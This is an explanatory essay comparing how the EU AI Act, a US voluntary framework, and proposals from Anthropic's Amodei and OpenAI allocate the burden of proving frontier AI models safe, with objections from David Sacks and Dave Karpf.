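The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can submit arguments that it doesn't. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has what courts call the burden of producing evidence, but the Commission has to find a reason to intervene.

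Even the burden of production has gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A regulator that has to prove danger will have difficulty doing so if companies can decide which dangers to report.

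American rules formally require less. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis under which this amounts to licensing in practice. If so, the builder bears the burden of proof but has no published standard to meet. In September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves.

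What happens when a testing deadline is missed can matter as much as the duty to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would make testing by a US government centre compulsory before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Any remaining doubt would therefore be resolved in the developer's favour, even if the centre was late only because it had too few staff.

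Amodei wants a stronger law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November he added that companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even training, if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The law would also limit the pace of progress, including by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

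Under Amodei's wording, the government would still have to find the risk unacceptable. OpenAI went further in one respect on the same day. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, the plan would require companies to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases". This puts the burden of persuasion on the builder, though it leaves open who would need to be confident.

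| | What the builder must provide | Who must persuade whom | If nobody is persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests, risk assessments, incident reports | The Commission must find grounds to restrict a model | The model stays on sale |
| US voluntary framework | Early access, if the company agrees | Nobody, officially | The company releases the model |
| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessments, outside tests, access for evaluators | The government must find an unacceptable risk | Work continues after any waiting period |
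| OpenAI's proposal | Evidence that safeguards work | The company must show this at each threshold | The company stays below the threshold |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Grounds for scientific consensus and public support | Supporters of building must win over both | The prohibition stays |

None of these rules sets a maximum acceptable risk. Amodei writes that good choices can make the risks "very small", and his test for blocking a model is whether its risk is "unacceptable". Compton's figure for the atmosphere may have been improvised, but it gave the physicists a number to compare their calculation with.

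The waiting period is easier to apply because it only requires counting days, but its value depends on what people find in that time. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, so a 90-day wait would have ended before the discovery. Evaluators looking for problems from the first day might have found it much sooner, which is a reason to combine the wait with Amodei's other measures.

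David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. A company with billions in revenue can afford evaluators and audits, but a start-up may not be able to. Sacks also thought the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, so a law could exempt most of these. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. Sacks's objection becomes stronger as a law covers more of these smaller models.

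Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, had objected to Amodei's September essay for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doubted that the company winning the race should decide how to slow it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei's concern had not led Anthropic to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of AI companies with bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

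The November proposal partly addresses Karpf's objection, since it would let the government block models, and Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Sacks's charge is harder to assess, because a company that feared its own technology might propose very similar rules to one that wanted to shut out competitors. A more informative test would be whether Anthropic would support the same rules if they let the government halt its next model while a rival's went ahead.
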